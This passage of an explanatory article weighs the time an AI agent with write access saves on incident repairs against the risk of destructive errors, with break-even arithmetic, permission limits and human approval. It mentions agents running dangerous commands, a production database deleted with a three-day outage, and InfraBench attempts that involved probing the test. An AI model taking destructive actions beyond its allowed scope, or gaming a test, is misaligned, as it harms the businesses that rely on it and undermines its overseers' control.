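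Agents could also help to decide which patches are urgent. A researcher at VulnCheck, a security company, counted 100,000 flaws that became public in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4 per cent. Attackers will no doubt use more of them, and some attacks go undetected, but an agent with read-only access could identify which of a company's systems contain the flaws already known to have been used, so that engineers patch them first.

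### When the time saved is worth the risk

Suppose that a company has 200 incidents a year and that an agent with write access would shorten each outage by an average of 15 minutes, counting its failed repairs. It would save 3,000 minutes a year. Now suppose that a destructive error, such as deleting a production database, would cause a three-day outage, or 4,320 minutes. These figures are invented, though PocketOS did wait about three days for its data. The result depends on how often the agent makes such an error:

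| Destructive errors | Expected minutes lost a year | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 repairs | 864 | 2,136 minutes saved |
| 1 in 288 repairs | 3,000 | No gain or loss |
| 1 in 100 repairs | 8,640 | 5,640 minutes lost |

The number of incidents doesn't affect the break-even rate, because it multiplies both the savings and the losses:

```
break-even error rate = minutes saved per repair / minutes lost per error
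                      = 15 / 4,320
                      = about 0.35 per cent
```

The company can estimate the time saved from its own records within a few months. Whether the agent is worth having depends on its error rate, which is much harder to measure. By the rule of three, the company would need about 864 repairs without a destructive error to be reasonably confident that the true rate was below 0.35 per cent. At 200 incidents a year, this would take more than four years, and the company would probably have changed the model several times by then.

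No benchmark can supply the number either. About 1 per cent of attempts in InfraBench included a dangerous command unrelated to probing the test, but few of those commands would have caused a three-day outage. Engineers also delete databases by mistake, as GitLab's did, so the company should use the difference between the agent's error rate and the engineers'. If engineers make one such error in 500 repairs and the agent makes one in 400, the agent adds one extra error per 2,000 repairs.

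The company has more control over how much damage an error can do. Removing one permission improves this calculation more than years of evidence about the agent's reliability would. If the agent can't delete anything and the worst it can do is cause an hour's outage, the break-even error rate rises to 15 / 60, or 25 per cent, so even an agent that makes mistakes fairly often would save time overall.

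On the same figures, if waiting for a person's approval adds five minutes to each repair, the total delay is 1,000 minutes a year. With one destructive error in 100 repairs, a reviewer who catches half of them saves 4,320 minutes, so approval is well worth requiring. A reviewer who catches 14 per cent, like Anthropic's testers, saves about 1,210 minutes, only slightly more than the delay. With one error in 1,000 repairs, even the better reviewer saves only 432 minutes, which is less than the delay.

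An average also doesn't show how losses are spread over time. A company can survive 288 outages of 15 minutes over a year and a half, but a small one might not survive the same downtime as three straight days without its bookings. Permanent data loss can't be measured in minutes of downtime, so the company would need a much lower error rate than the break-even figure for an agent that could cause it.
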